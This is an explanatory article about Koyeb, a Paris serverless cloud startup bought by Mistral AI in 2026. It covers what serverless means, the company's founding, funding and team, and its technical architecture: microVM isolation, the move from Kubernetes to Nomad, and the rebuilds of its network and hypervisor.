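# Koyeb, the Paris serverless cloud company bought by Mistral AI

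## What Koyeb was, and what "serverless" means

Koyeb was a cloud computing company in Paris, started by three former executives of the French cloud provider Scaleway. It ran other people's software, from small websites to large AI models, on servers that it set up and maintained, and it charged by the second. Its customers were software developers and businesses that wanted to put an application online without managing the servers. On 17 February 2026, Koyeb (2026) announced an agreement to join Mistral AI, when it was running tens of thousands of applications in ten locations worldwide.

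Mistral AI, also based in Paris, develops open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Koyeb was Mistral's first acquisition and was to become part of Mistral Compute, the cloud business Mistral had announced in June 2025.

Koyeb described its service as serverless, meaning that the provider runs the servers and the customer supplies only code or a container. Jonas, Khandelwal and colleagues concede in *Cloud Programming Simplified* (2019) that the term is arguably an oxymoron, since there are still servers. It has stuck because it describes the customer's side of the arrangement, in which there are no servers to manage.

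### From a code repository to a public address

Koyeb's *Deploy with GitHub* includes among its examples a small Python web application written with Flask, a common toolkit for building websites. The developer keeps the code on the website GitHub in a repository, a project folder with a record of every change. To put the application online, the developer gives Koyeb access to the repository and picks the branch, or line of versions, to publish.

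Koyeb then copies the repository and builds it. By default, a tool called a buildpack identifies the programming language from the files, installs the libraries the code depends on and packs the result into a container image. Developers who want control over each step can instead put a Dockerfile, a written recipe for the image, in the repository. A container is a package holding an application and everything it needs to run. Many containers can run on one machine because they share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware.

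The developer has chosen a region where the image will run, such as Frankfurt or Washington, and an instance size. An instance is one running copy of the application, with a fixed share of processor and memory and, optionally, a GPU, the type of chip that does most of the arithmetic in AI models. Koyeb's "small" size, for example, has one virtual processor core and one gigabyte of memory.

Sharing a kernel provides only weak isolation between different customers' programs, and Koyeb's *Lightweight Virtualization* rates the security of this arrangement as low by default. Koyeb therefore runs each instance inside a stripped-down virtual machine that starts fast. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, separate from the others on the same server. Koyeb's virtual machines run on bare metal, meaning physical servers that Koyeb has to itself, with no other provider's virtualization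 layer on them.

Once the instance has started, Koyeb checks whether the application answers. If it does, the instance joins the group that receives visitors' requests, according to Koyeb's *Instances*. If the instance later stops working properly, Koyeb removes it from the group and shuts it down.

Koyeb also gives the application a public address under Koyeb's own domain, made up of the names of the application and the developer's organization and a short code, and encrypts the traffic to it. A visitor's request goes first to a nearby edge location, a site whose servers answer from a stored copy or pass the request to the nearest place where the application is running. Koyeb (2021) counted 55 edge locations. If the application has several instances in a region, Koyeb spreads requests over the healthy ones. If none are left, Koyeb's *Edge Network* allows requests to be passed to another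 region.

The developer sets a minimum and maximum number of instances and a target for how busy each should be, measured as a percentage of processor or memory use or as requests per second. As the site's traffic changes, Koyeb adds or removes instances to stay near the target. If the minimum is zero, Koyeb stops the last instance after five minutes without traffic, and the next visitor has to wait until the application can answer again, a delay called a cold start. According to Koyeb's *Scale-to-Zero*, the delay is one to five seconds. For applications that need no GPU, Koyeb also had a faster method that saved a copy of the instance's memory before stopping it, which cut the delay to about 200 milliseconds.

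An AI model is deployed the same way. The developer supplies a container with the model inside and picks an instance size with a GPU, which then runs inference, the use of a trained model to produce answers. Stopping an idle application matters much more here because GPU instances are expensive. Koyeb listed an instance with one Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip, at $2.50 an hour, roughly 170 times the price of the small instance. A model used for a few minutes every few hours would leave that chip idle for most of the day.

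When the developer next sends a code change to GitHub, Koyeb automatically rebuilds and redeploys the application, replacing the old version only if the new deployment succeeds. *Deploy to Koyeb*, a guide from the database software company Prisma, also describes this automatic process for a Node.js application.

How much work does this remove? Jonas and colleagues list eight jobs that fall to anyone who runs an application on rented virtual machines:

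- keeping spare copies in case a machine fails
- placing copies far apart in case of a disaster
- sharing out requests between machines
- adding and removing machines as demand changes
- watching that the service still works
- keeping logs
- upgrading and patching the system
- moving to newer machines as they become available

The fourth job alone has eight steps, starting with noticing that the system needs another machine and ending with sending that machine test traffic. Jonas and colleagues give the example of a phone application that sends photographs to the cloud to be made into thumbnails. The code might be a few dozen lines long, and writing it is trivial compared with setting up the servers.

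The developer of the Flask application does none of these jobs by hand, but still sets how many copies to run, in which regions, and how busy an instance may get before Koyeb adds another. The developer is also responsible for the application's own bugs and, if they write a Dockerfile, for choosing the software inside the container.

### How serverless differs from other cloud services

Companies use "serverless" loosely. Kounev, Herbst and colleagues (2023), in *Serverless Computing*, compared six often-cited definitions, found them inconsistent, and proposed their own. Under their definition, the customer does not allocate or manage servers, even virtual ones, and the provider bills in small increments for the resources the application uses.

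Serverless differs from the classic cloud product, rented virtual servers such as Amazon's EC2, in who looks after the operating system. An EC2 customer controls nearly everything from the kernel upward and so has to maintain it. In an example from the University of Würzburg, where Kounev works, a web shop that rents virtual machines must secure them, prevent overloads and recover from failures itself.

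Kubernetes is a program that places containers on a group of servers, called a cluster, and restarts containers that fail. In a managed version, such as Google Kubernetes Engine, the provider keeps Kubernetes itself running, but the customer still reserves the cluster's capacity and pays for it however little runs there. Koyeb differs in that its customers have no cluster to reserve.

Heroku, a closer relative, is a platform as a service, on which developers hand over their code and the provider runs it. Jonas and colleagues distinguish serverless computing from such platforms mainly by its ability to scale down to nothing when demand disappears. Some people have argued that the two are the same thing under different names. AWS Lambda, Amazon's serverless product, used no resources and cost nothing when there was no demand, and it billed in steps of a tenth of a second when other services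 with automatic scaling charged by the hour. Kounev and colleagues draw a less sharp line. They count some platforms as a service as serverless, depending on how much of the operation the provider has automated, and they note that Google App Engine came close from its early days.

Lambda offers functions as a service, which are short pieces of code that run once per event, such as a user uploading a picture. Amazon introduced it in 2014 and it made the word "serverless" popular, so many people treat serverless and functions as a service as the same thing. Koyeb's customers instead hand over a whole application, which can stay up between requests and hold connections open. A Lambda function ends after handling its event, and in 2019 Lambda limited each one to 15 minutes and about three gigabytes of memory. Kounev and colleagues also count as serverless those services that run containers without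 visible servers, such as Google Cloud Run and AWS Fargate. Koyeb's main product was of this type.

### The instance that runs all day

One common way of using Koyeb fits the definition of serverless badly. Suppose the developer of the Flask application keeps one small instance running all month so that no visitor has to wait for a cold start. Koyeb stopped idle instances only if customers switched that option on. Koyeb's *Pricing Frequently Asked Questions* calculates the bill as the number of instances, times the seconds they run, times the price per second for their size. A month of 31 days has 2,678,400 seconds, so at $0.000004 a second the developer owes $10.71, whether the site has thousands of visitors or none.

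This is payment for reserved capacity, so it does not meet the second part of the definition. With idle stopping on, if all the visitors come within one unbroken hour each day, the instance runs for 65 minutes a day, including the five-minute wait before it stops, and the same month costs about 48 cents.

A service can be serverless even if the customer has to pick a size. Lambda, the standard example, has customers choose an amount of memory for their functions. What the customer pays for unused capacity matters more. Koyeb charged for the whole instance as long as it was awake, including processor capacity the application wasn't using. Cloudflare, an American internet company with a rival container service, also has customers pick a size and charges for all the memory and disk that come with it, but it charges for processor time only while the application is using the processor.

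Definitions of serverless also differ on scaling. Koyeb's customers could fix the number of instances by hand. Jonas and colleagues require a serverless service to scale automatically, so a customer who does this falls outside their definition. Kounev and colleagues deliberately leave automatic scaling out of theirs. They reason that if the provider runs the machines and bills only for what the application consumes, the customer has no reason to care how the provider matches supply to demand. That argument depends on billing by consumption, so it hardly applies to someone who pays for a fixed number of instances around the clock.

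Koyeb's own staff seem to have recognized that its service was not yet fully serverless. The company had used the word "serverless" since 2020, but in Koyeb's *New Eco Instances* (2023) its chief executive, Yann Léger, wrote that automatic scaling and scaling to zero were still to come, "to provide a true serverless experience". Automatic scaling arrived in February 2024 and scaling to zero in December. Koyeb's *Scale to Zero* (2024) said the combination "makes serverless real". Until that December, by the test that Jonas and colleagues apply to Heroku, Koyeb's ordinary paid service was closer to Heroku than to Lambda.

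Koyeb was serverless in the sense that its customers had no server to maintain, whatever settings they chose. Serverless can also mean paying only for use, and Koyeb fit that meaning only for customers who let their applications stop. Even they paid for whole instances while their applications were running. Kounev and colleagues expect cases like this and write that there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether a platform is serverless.

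### Timeline

The dates are those of Koyeb's own announcements.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | Koyeb opens early access to its first product, a serverless platform for processing data |
| November 2020 | Customers can run their own containers and functions |
| May 2022 | The platform for full applications enters public preview, with over 3,000 applications running |
| November 2023 | Koyeb announces a $7 million seed round |
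| June 2024 | GPU instances enter public preview |
| December 2024 | Scaling to zero enters public preview |
| November 2025 | Koyeb launches sandboxes, isolated environments for AI agents, in public preview |
| February 2026 | Koyeb announces the agreement to join Mistral AI |

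## The founders, the funding and the team

Koyeb's three founders, Yann Léger, Édouard Bonlieu and Bastien Chatelard, had worked in the cloud industry since 2011. They were all on the founding team of Scaleway, which Koyeb calls Europe's second-largest cloud provider.

According to Welcome to the Jungle's *Koyeb*, a profile on a recruitment site, Léger was a core engineer at the French internet provider Free before becoming a managing director and vice president at Scaleway. Free and Scaleway both belong to the telecoms group Iliad. Chatelard was a backend developer at LogSafe before joining Scaleway as a DevOps engineer, automating how software gets onto servers. He then headed research and development, and later became vice president of site reliability engineering, which keeps services running. Bonlieu was a software engineer at Logaviv and at Total's oil exploration and production business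 before joining Scaleway. There he promoted the product to developers as a "cloud evangelist" and later became vice president of product marketing. At Koyeb, Léger became chief executive, Bonlieu took charge of the product and Chatelard took charge of the technology.

Scaleway first rented out whole physical servers with ARM processors, a chip design best known from mobile phones, according to All Things Open's *Yann Léger*, a conference biography. Customers could get a server quickly, but the founders say they saw many of them struggle to run it. Koyeb was meant to take over that work and cut the time needed to deploy an application from months to minutes. The founders give no figures for how common the problem was, and they were selling a solution to it. Still, their account fits the long list of tasks that Jonas and colleagues found anyone renting virtual machines has to handle.

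### When Koyeb began

Koyeb was probably founded in 2019, though some published accounts say 2020 or 2021. In October 2020, Koyeb (2020) wrote that the founders had started a year earlier as a team of three. Station F's *Koyeb raises €1.4 million to build the next generation multi-cloud provider* (2020) also gives 2019. Station F is a startup campus in Paris, and Koyeb was in its Founders Program at the time.

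Koyeb's company registration number also suggests that it was formed around April 2019. Its *Terms of Service* (2021) gives the number, from the commercial register at Nanterre, west of Paris, as 850 183 948. French companies receive these numbers in roughly rising order, so other companies' records help to date Koyeb's. Insee's *Situation au répertoire Sirene* (2026), an extract from the national statistics office's business directory, lists an unrelated company numbered 844 050 971 as active from 19 November 2018. Another extract, from Insee (2025), lists one numbered 852 378 611 as active from 13 June 2019. Koyeb's number lies nearly three-quarters of the way from the first to the second, which gives the April date. This is only an estimate, since a company's official start of activity can differ from the day it received its number.

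The later founding dates mark stages in the development of Koyeb's products. SiliconANGLE's *French serverless platform startup Koyeb raises $7M* (2023) and Shih's *Mistral AI acquires Koyeb for serverless platform; building compute infrastructure service* (2026) give 2020, the year Koyeb first gave customers access. Chowdhry's *Mistral AI Acquiring Koyeb To Advance Buildout Of AI Infrastructure* (2026) and ITdaily's *Mistral AI expands AI infrastructure with acquisition of Koyeb* give 2021, probably from the founders' announcement of the sale, which dates the effort to build "the next-generation of cloud infrastructure" to that year. Koyeb began work on its platform for whole applications in 2021, after it had raised money and released a different product.

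### A first product for processing data

In July 2020, Koyeb opened a product for processing files and other data to early users. Its listing on BetaList, a site for new startups, describes workflows for images, video, audio and documents. Like Amazon's Lambda, the service ran a program each time an event occurred, such as the arrival of a file.

Suppose a business wanted a thumbnail of every photograph its users uploaded. Its developer first connected a file store, either one that Koyeb managed or an existing account with Amazon or Google, and then chose a ready-made function from Koyeb's catalog, such as one that resized images to a width of 150 pixels. When a photograph arrived through Koyeb's storage gateway, the gateway sent an event with the file's name and location. Koyeb then started the function and gave it temporary credentials for the store so it could fetch and process the photograph.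 If many photographs arrived at once, Koyeb started more copies of the function, up to a default limit of ten.

Station F compared this to Zapier, a service that links web applications so that an event in one sets off an action in another. The other half of Koyeb's pitch was "multi-cloud", the use of several cloud providers together. One provider might be better at recognizing images and another at detecting emotion in a voice, and Koyeb would connect them so that the customer didn't have to. One Koyeb tutorial used Amazon's image recognition to label media files and another company, Algolia, to make them searchable. By November 2020 Koyeb fully supported storage from Amazon and Google, and support for six more providers, including Scaleway, was in preview.

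That month Koyeb (2020) also began to accept customers' own code in Python or Node.js, and containers holding anything else. Each run had one virtual processor core and one gigabyte of memory. Unlike on Lambda, jobs had no time limit. Koyeb suggested the service for slow background work, such as scraping websites, generating reports and running heavy calculations on batches of database records.

### From processing files to hosting applications

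Koyeb began work on its second platform, for whole applications, in early 2021. It had given some of the reasons in its November 2020 announcement. Users had repeatedly asked to run their own code, because a catalog of ready-made functions could not contain rules specific to their business. Koyeb had also concluded from its research that many developers tried functions, found them too restrictive and moved to a container service.

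Koyeb's first product also couldn't start a function in response to an ordinary web request, a feature the company was still developing in November 2020. A customer could use Koyeb to resize photographs uploaded to a website, but apparently had to host the website itself elsewhere. The product therefore addressed only a small part of the problem the founders had described at Scaleway, where customers struggled to operate their infrastructure as a whole.

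The founders gave a different reason in 2026. *Koyeb Joins Mistral AI to Signal Wind of Change for AI Infrastructure* quotes them as saying they had seen ordinary processor capacity become a commodity while advanced, high-performance platforms "remained complex and expensive to operate". They wrote this five years afterward, while announcing a sale to an AI company that wanted such a platform, so the requests and research that Koyeb described in 2020 are better evidence of what the founders were thinking at the time.

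The change also made multi-cloud less important. In October 2020 Koyeb expected the use of several clouds to shape the coming decade, and its product existed largely to connect them. During 2021 it replaced the Kubernetes system that ran its customers' applications with software it had assembled itself. By November 2023 it was stressing that it ran this software on bare metal and did not depend on the large cloud companies' technology or prices. Koyeb's *Master Services Agreement* (2024) still calls the product a "multi-cloud platform".

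When the new platform entered public preview on 17 May 2022, Koyeb reported that over 10,000 developers had joined during the private preview and that over 3,000 applications were running. Most of those developers were therefore probably not running anything. Koyeb did not say how many developers paid. By November 2023 it reported over 50,000 developers and teams.

### Two funding rounds

Koyeb announced two investment rounds. The first was a pre-seed round, which typically pays for a company's first employees. The second, a seed round, came after the new platform opened to the public.

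| | Pre-seed | Seed |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2020 | 2 November 2023 |
| Amount | €1.4 million | $7 million |
| Lead investor | ISAI | Serena |
| Other funds and companies | Kima Ventures, AceCap, Plug and Play Ventures | ISAI, Samsung Next, MongoDB, AceCap, MangoCap, Raise Phiture |
| Individuals in this round only | Sébastien Lucas (Oxalide), Eric Ouisse (Ziwo), Dominique Vidal (Index Ventures) | Udi Nachmany (Snyk) |
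| Stated purpose | Build the core team and support users | Add locations and features, and support more business customers |

For the pre-seed round, the founders looked for angel investors (people who put their own money into young companies) with experience in the cloud industry. Jean-David Chamboredon and Juliette Mopin led the round for ISAI, a French fund backed by more than 250 technology entrepreneurs. Those entrepreneurs were the fund's backers, although AIN.UA's *French cloud sector startup Koyeb raises $1.6 million* (2020) describes them as participants in the round. Koyeb also thanked two institutional partners, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the startup accelerator Wilco, for participating.

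Two early investors had close links to the founders' line of work. Xavier Niel, who invested through Kima Ventures, controlled the founders' former employer as the majority shareholder of Iliad. Zachary Smith had co-founded Packet, which rented out bare-metal servers, and was running the bare-metal business of the data center company Equinix. Koyeb later built its platform on bare metal and named Equinix Metal as a technology partner.

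Eight earlier investors put more money into Koyeb in 2023, after it had dropped its first product. They were Smith; Justin Ziegler, co-founder of the online marketplace PriceMinister; Alexis Lê-Quôc, co-founder of the monitoring company Datadog; Hank Vigil of AceCap and Marc Jalabert, both formerly of Microsoft; Amirhossein Malekzadeh, co-founder of Logmatic.io; Philippe Besnard, an investor and advertising entrepreneur; and Fabrice Bernhard, co-founder of the software consultancy Theodo.

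Bertrand Diard and Floriane de Maupeou led Koyeb's seed round on behalf of the French venture capital firm Serena. Koyeb's *We raised $7M to Simplify App Deployment with our Global Serverless Platform* (2023) lists the database company MongoDB as both an investor and a technology partner. Samsung's investment arm, Samsung Next, wrote in *Why we invested in Koyeb, the next-gen serverless platform* that it liked that Koyeb could run applications close to their users, which shortens delays, and that developers did not have to rewrite their code. It also cited a forecast that the serverless computing market would reach $30 billion by 2027, though the size of the whole market is little guide to the share a company of Koyeb's size could win.

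In a message to users about the round, Koyeb named GPUs as its top priority, followed by automatic scaling and stopping idle applications. All three had reached public preview by the end of 2024.

The two rounds came to about $8.6 million, or about €8 million. Welcome to the Jungle and AIN.UA both convert the €1.4 million pre-seed to $1.6 million, which matches the October 2020 exchange rate of about $1.17 to the euro. The $7 million seed was worth roughly €6.6 million at the November 2023 rate of about $1.07. Some later profiles mention only one of the rounds, such as Wellfound's *Koyeb careers*, which gives $1.6 million as the total.

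Koyeb gave no valuation when it announced its seed round, but the share capital listed in its legal terms allows a rough estimate. Share capital, which counts shares at their face value, rose from €37,518.80 in April 2021 to €49,457.54 in June 2024. If the face value of each share did not change, the shares issued between those dates made up about 24% of the company. Some may have gone to employees or other investors, so the seed investors received at most 24% in new shares. If they spent the whole $7 million on those shares, the round valued Koyeb at $29 million or more.

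### A team of 16

Koyeb stayed small. A version of its company page from after the seed round lists 11 people. Besides the founders, there were three software engineers, a product manager, a "growth engineer", a head of partnerships, a recruiter, and an engineer who worked with outside developers. The growth engineer, Alisdair Broshar, co-wrote many of Koyeb's posts about its technology. The page was probably incomplete, because three people who signed posts on Koyeb's blog in late 2024 are missing from it.

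Recruitment sites are less precise, with Wellfound listing 11 to 50 people and Welcome to the Jungle 21 to 100. If the second range was right, Koyeb had shrunk by the time of the sale, but such profiles are often out of date or wrong. Welcome to the Jungle also lists the company in New York, although Koyeb's registered office was in Boulogne-Billancourt, just outside Paris.

Reports of the sale in February 2026 differ on how many people were moving to Mistral. Mistral's press release named the three co-founders and a 13-member team, but left unclear whether the 13 included the founders. Reuters's *France's AI company Mistral buys cloud service startup Koyeb* (Landauro, 2026) lists 13 employees and three co-founders, or 16 people in all. SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI acquires AI infrastructure startup Koyeb* (2026) also gives 16, but Techzine's *Mistral AI secures its first acquisition with Koyeb*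 includes the founders among the 13.

Koyeb's team very likely had 16 people, including the founders. *Mistral AI and Koyeb* (2026), a graphic-3d blog post that appears to reproduce another announcement by Mistral, refers to a team of 16 "including its three co-founders".

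## How Koyeb isolated and connected its customers' applications

A single Koyeb server ran applications from many unrelated customers, and Koyeb had no practical way to check their code. It had to stop one customer's program from reading another's data or taking more than its share of the machine. The isolation also had to use little memory, which Koyeb could otherwise sell, and let applications start and run quickly.

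### Containers and microVMs

Containers only partly isolate customers' applications from one another. Linux gives each container its own view of the server's files, programs and network connections, and limits how much memory and processor time it can use. But all the containers on a server share one kernel, and a program sends it a request, known as a system call, whenever it opens a file or sends data. A malicious program may be able to exploit a flaw in the kernel to take over the whole server, including other customers' applications.

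In April 2021 Koyeb described three ways to strengthen the isolation. The first is to filter system calls so that a program can make only certain ones. This adds the least overhead, but the permitted calls still go to the shared kernel. The second is to put a substitute kernel between the program and the real kernel, as Google's gVisor does. gVisor intercepts all of the program's system calls and makes its own calls to the real kernel. The third is to give each application a virtual machine with its own kernel and use processor features to keep the machines apart, so that a program that takes over its kernel is still inside its virtual machine.

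Koyeb rated this last kind of virtual machine as highly secure, but traditional ones took tens of seconds to boot, compared with milliseconds for a container. Firecracker, an open-source program from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), cuts the boot time by leaving out simulated hardware that a web application doesn't need. Koyeb ran its customers' containers in the resulting virtual machines, called microVMs. According to Firecracker's website, each microVM has only five simulated devices, boots in under 125 milliseconds and has a memory overhead of less than about five megabytes. Fewer devices also mean less code in which an attacker might find a flaw.

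According to AWS's security bulletin *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), Firecracker's companion program, the jailer, adds a second line of defense in case someone escapes from a microVM. Another bulletin, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), disclosed a flaw, since fixed, that under some conditions might have let an attacker inside a microVM run code on the server. AWS nonetheless uses Firecracker for Lambda, which runs customers' functions more than 15 trillion times a month.

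### Why Koyeb moved its customers off Kubernetes

Koyeb first ran its customers' applications on Kubernetes, which let it build a working product quickly and gave it more control than the ready-made container services of larger cloud companies. It had considered building on those services, but it would have inherited their limits. It had also considered installing its own servers, as the founders had done before, but by then there were plenty to rent. Problems began once customers could run their own code and containers.

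In July 2021 Koyeb gave six reasons for moving to something else. It said it was writing as a cloud provider, and some of its complaints matter much less to a business that runs only its own software.

| Koyeb's complaint about Kubernetes | Whom it affects |
|---|---|
| Complexity: Koyeb needed to extend the core of Kubernetes, and found it hard to understand how it worked and why | Everyone has to learn Kubernetes, but few businesses need to change its core |
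| Isolation: running Firecracker under Kubernetes was still experimental | Cloud providers and others who run strangers' code |
| Several regions: each data center needed a full cluster with its own control software | Any business that runs Kubernetes in several places, though few plan for dozens |
| Cluster size: one cluster can hold only a limited number of servers | Very large operators |
| Upgrades: Koyeb had to upgrade every two months, and testing each new version was becoming a full-time job | Anyone who runs Kubernetes without a managed service |
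| Overhead: Kubernetes took up 10% to 25% of each server's memory | Everyone, but especially companies that sell the memory |

Cluster size was probably more a problem Koyeb expected than one it already had. The company wanted to run millions of containers on thousands of servers, but ten months later it reported just over 3,000 applications. The same post advised companies outside the infrastructure business to use a service like Koyeb, so it was partly a sales pitch.

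Isolation was probably the hardest complaint to work around at the time. Koyeb had tried gVisor on Kubernetes and found its performance disappointing, and the remaining option, Firecracker, did not yet work well with Kubernetes. This complaint is now largely out of date. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) describes a feature of Amazon's managed Kubernetes, launched in November 2026, that runs each copy of an application in its own Firecracker microVM. Customers turn it on by adding one line to the application's settings, at no extra charge. In KubeFM's interview *GPU Containers as a Service* (2026), the engineer Landon Clipp describes using Kubernetes with virtual machines to isolate different customers' GPU applications on the same server.

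An overhead of 10% to 25% would take up 25.6 to 64 gigabytes on a server with 256 gigabytes of memory. Koyeb put the overhead of its new system at about 100 megabytes, or 0.04% of that server's memory. The difference is enough for 25 to 63 of Koyeb's small instances, which have one gigabyte each. At $10.71 a month each, these instances would bring in about $270 to $675 a month per server, if the server had enough processor cores and Koyeb had enough customers.

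Koyeb did not explain how it measured these figures, and the real saving may have been smaller. The 10% to 25% was for the kubelet, the program that Kubernetes runs on every server to start and watch containers. Its memory use doesn't necessarily double on a server twice the size. If Koyeb measured it on servers with 32 gigabytes, for example, the kubelet was using only 3.2 to 8 gigabytes. The 100 megabytes probably also leaves something out, since 250 microVMs with an overhead of nearly five megabytes each would need more than a gigabyte, though that is still far below 25.6 gigabytes.

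### Nomad, bare metal and the control plane

Koyeb's platform had a data plane, which ran customers' applications, and a control plane, which received customers' instructions and managed the data plane. Koyeb moved only the data plane off Kubernetes. It rented bare-metal servers, installed a version of Linux called CoreOS, and ran the microVMs directly on it.

Koyeb used Nomad, from the American software company HashiCorp, instead of Kubernetes. Both are orchestrators, which decide which server runs each instance. Nomad does less than Kubernetes and leaves networking to other software, which suited Koyeb because it wanted to choose each part itself. Koyeb wrote an extension that let Nomad start Firecracker microVMs.

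Koyeb's *Building a global deployment platform is hard, here is why*, from October 2023, explains what happened when a developer deployed an application:

1. The control plane saved the developer's order in a database. The order listed the container image, the amount of memory, the number of instances and the regions.
2. A program called a worker split the order into one order per region and sent each to the Nomad servers in charge of that region.
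3. The Nomad servers chose a physical machine with room for the instance.
4. A Nomad agent, a small program on that machine, started a microVM with the container inside and reported back.

If a machine failed, the Nomad servers had agents on other machines start its instances again.

Koyeb kept its control plane on Kubernetes because it could not safely run it on its own platform. If the platform had broken down, the software needed to repair it would have been down too. Koyeb gave no other reason, but most of its complaints about Kubernetes also mattered less for the control plane. It ran only Koyeb's own code, so there were no customers to isolate from one another, and it needed far fewer servers than the customers' applications did.

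Until late 2022 Koyeb had only one region, in Europe. When it prepared to open a second near Washington, it could not use Nomad servers in Europe to manage the machines there, because the delay would have been too long and the constant traffic expensive. It therefore gave each region its own Nomad servers and ran them on a Kubernetes cluster on the same continent. It aimed to keep the delay between these servers and the region's machines to 40 milliseconds or less. A single global cluster, also on Kubernetes, held customer accounts, billing and the main database.

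Koyeb eventually ran a separate Nomad cluster for every region, so that a Nomad failure in one could not spread to the others. It had earlier criticized Kubernetes for needing a separate cluster in every location, and in 2021 it had praised Nomad for working across several locations without extra effort. Separating the regions meant that Koyeb had to write its own software to handle the failure of a whole region. The arrangement was still lighter than the Kubernetes one it had criticized, because each region's control software was only a small set of programs on a cluster that several regions could share.

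If the global cluster failed, customers could not deploy anything new, but applications already running would continue. Koyeb tested this by accident when its staff deleted the global cluster of its staging system, a copy of the platform used for testing. The staging regions kept working. The design also made new regions quicker to open. Koyeb worked for months on the first, Frankfurt, then opened Washington in less than a month. In the summer of 2023 it added San Francisco, Paris, Tokyo and Singapore in half the time Washington had taken.

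### The path of a request

Koyeb's *Building a Multi-Region Service Mesh with Kuma/Envoy, Anycast BGP, and mTLS* (2021) follows a visitor's request through the network. Suppose someone in Chicago opens an application that runs in Frankfurt and Washington. Their browser looks up the application's name and gets an IP address, the number computers use to find each other on the internet.

An IP address usually leads to one place, but Koyeb announced the same address from all of its edge locations, a technique called anycast. Internet providers use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell each other which addresses they can reach and by what route. Each provider sends requests along the route it prefers, which usually leads to a nearby edge location, though not always the nearest, because business agreements and politics also affect the choice. If an edge location stops working, providers drop the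 routes to it and send the traffic elsewhere.

The request then goes through these steps:

1. The browser sets up an encrypted connection to a server at the edge location. This takes several messages back and forth, so it is faster with a server nearby than with one across an ocean.
2. If the edge server has a valid stored copy of the page, the journey ends there.
3. Otherwise it finds out from the control plane which region running the application is nearest, in this case Washington. It keeps the answer for later requests.
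4. It sends the request to a gateway in Washington, which picks one of the application's instances there.
5. The gateway passes the request to a small program on the same physical server as the instance. This program, called a proxy, decrypts the request and hands it to the microVM.

The application's response goes back the same way.

The gateway and the proxies were copies of Envoy, an open-source program that receives and forwards network traffic. Each instance had its own proxy running beside it, called a sidecar. Kuma, another open-source program, sent all the proxies their settings, such as where to find other services and whose requests to refuse. Together they formed a service mesh, a private network through which a customer's applications could find and reach each other, even in different regions.

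Koyeb protected the links between the edge, the gateway and the proxies with mutual TLS. TLS is the encryption browsers use for secure websites. Normally only the website has to prove its identity with a certificate, but in mutual TLS both sides do, so an outsider who discovered a proxy's address couldn't connect to it directly. Customers didn't have to set this up.

Koyeb could still read the traffic despite this protection, because its edge server had to decrypt each request to check for a stored copy of the response. Customers therefore had to trust Koyeb with the content.

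### The network rebuild of 2024

Kuma and its sidecar proxies worked until Koyeb was running tens of thousands of applications. By then they had made deployment slow, because whenever Koyeb put an application online, it had to work out new network settings and send them to a large number of proxies around the world. Each proxy also added a small delay to all the traffic entering or leaving its instance.

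Koyeb announced in *70% Faster Deployments and High-Performance Private Network* (2024) that it had replaced Kuma and the sidecars with Cilium, networking software based on eBPF, which runs small programs safely inside the Linux kernel. The kernel could now direct an instance's traffic without a separate proxy and encrypt it with the WireGuard protocol. Koyeb kept Envoy only to spread requests across an application's instances. According to *Changelog #66*, the company moved Paris to the new network first and planned to move Tokyo next. By 17 September 2024, all new deployments in every region used it, and customers did not have to change anything.

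Koyeb reported that new applications went online within 90 seconds, and sometimes within a couple of seconds, down from up to five minutes. The "70% faster" in the title matches the drop in the longest time, from 300 seconds to 90. Koyeb gave no average, so the typical gain could have been larger or smaller. It jokingly warned that the figures might not hold for a container with a 200-gigabyte AI model. Bandwidth on the private network rose to as much as 10 gigabits a second, but Koyeb did not give the earlier figure.

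Koyeb also said in the announcement that errors in distributing network settings were "gone", but slow deployments later returned. Koyeb's *From Envoy to Consul* (2025) reported that an application usually answered its first request within 30 seconds of a successful deployment, but that this had recently risen to several minutes at times. Engineers traced the problem to Consul, the software that tracked where services were running and whether they were healthy. In early 2026, Koyeb's *Changelog #112* reported another speedup in spreading network changes. The headline gave the gain as 50%, the top of the 30% to 50% range in Koyeb's benchmark.

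### From Firecracker to Cloud Hypervisor

Koyeb later replaced Firecracker as well, because it did not work with GPUs. An application in a virtual machine can normally use a GPU only if the provider gives the virtual machine direct control of the physical chip, which is called PCI passthrough. Firecracker, which included only what a small web application needs, did not support it.

In August 2025 Koyeb said it had switched to Cloud Hypervisor, a similar program that supports more kinds of hardware, so that it could run every application the same way, with or without a GPU. The two programs share some code, so the change was less drastic than a move to a traditional virtual machine would have been.

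Koyeb did not say exactly when it switched from Firecracker. After September 2024, Koyeb still stated on its home page that all applications ran in Firecracker microVMs. That can't have been true of GPU instances, which Koyeb had offered since June 2024, so the page was either out of date or simplified. Koyeb may have run Firecracker and its replacement side by side for a while.

Koyeb added Kata Containers, an open-source layer between the orchestrator and the virtual machines, to make any future change easier. Nomad starts a container through containerd, a widely used program for running containers. Kata then starts a virtual machine, puts the container inside and presents the result to containerd as an ordinary container. In theory, Koyeb can replace the program that creates the virtual machines without changing anything above Kata. Its engineers wrote that they were using Cloud Hypervisor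 but might use something else in the future.

To save idle virtual machines and wake them again, Koyeb had to modify Kata to restore their network connections. It also had to stop using virtio-fs, which gives a virtual machine access to folders on the server, because a bug in Cloud Hypervisor prevented machines using virtio-fs from waking properly.

An AWS engineer disputed Koyeb's reason for leaving Firecracker, replying that Firecracker had supported PCI passthrough since version 1.13. The release notes for that version do not support this. They describe optional PCI support for simulated devices, which lets a microVM's simulated disk or network card connect to it the way a PCI device would. They list nothing that would give a microVM control of a physical GPU.

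The new feature was a step toward passthrough, which may explain the confusion. In April and May 2026, Firecracker contributor ShadowCurse (2026) wrote code that would add real passthrough for GPUs and other devices. The code works only with the PCI support from version 1.13 switched on. Firecracker's notes for version 1.16, from around June 2026, still did not include passthrough. InfoQ reported that the microVM feature AWS launched for Kubernetes in November 2026 doesn't offer GPU passthrough either.

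Koyeb was therefore right that Firecracker could not run its GPU instances. Even ShadowCurse's code would not have met all of Koyeb's needs, because Koyeb wanted to save and restore idle AI models, and the code cannot save and restore a microVM with a physical device attached.

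## Adding capacity with demand and shutting down idle applications

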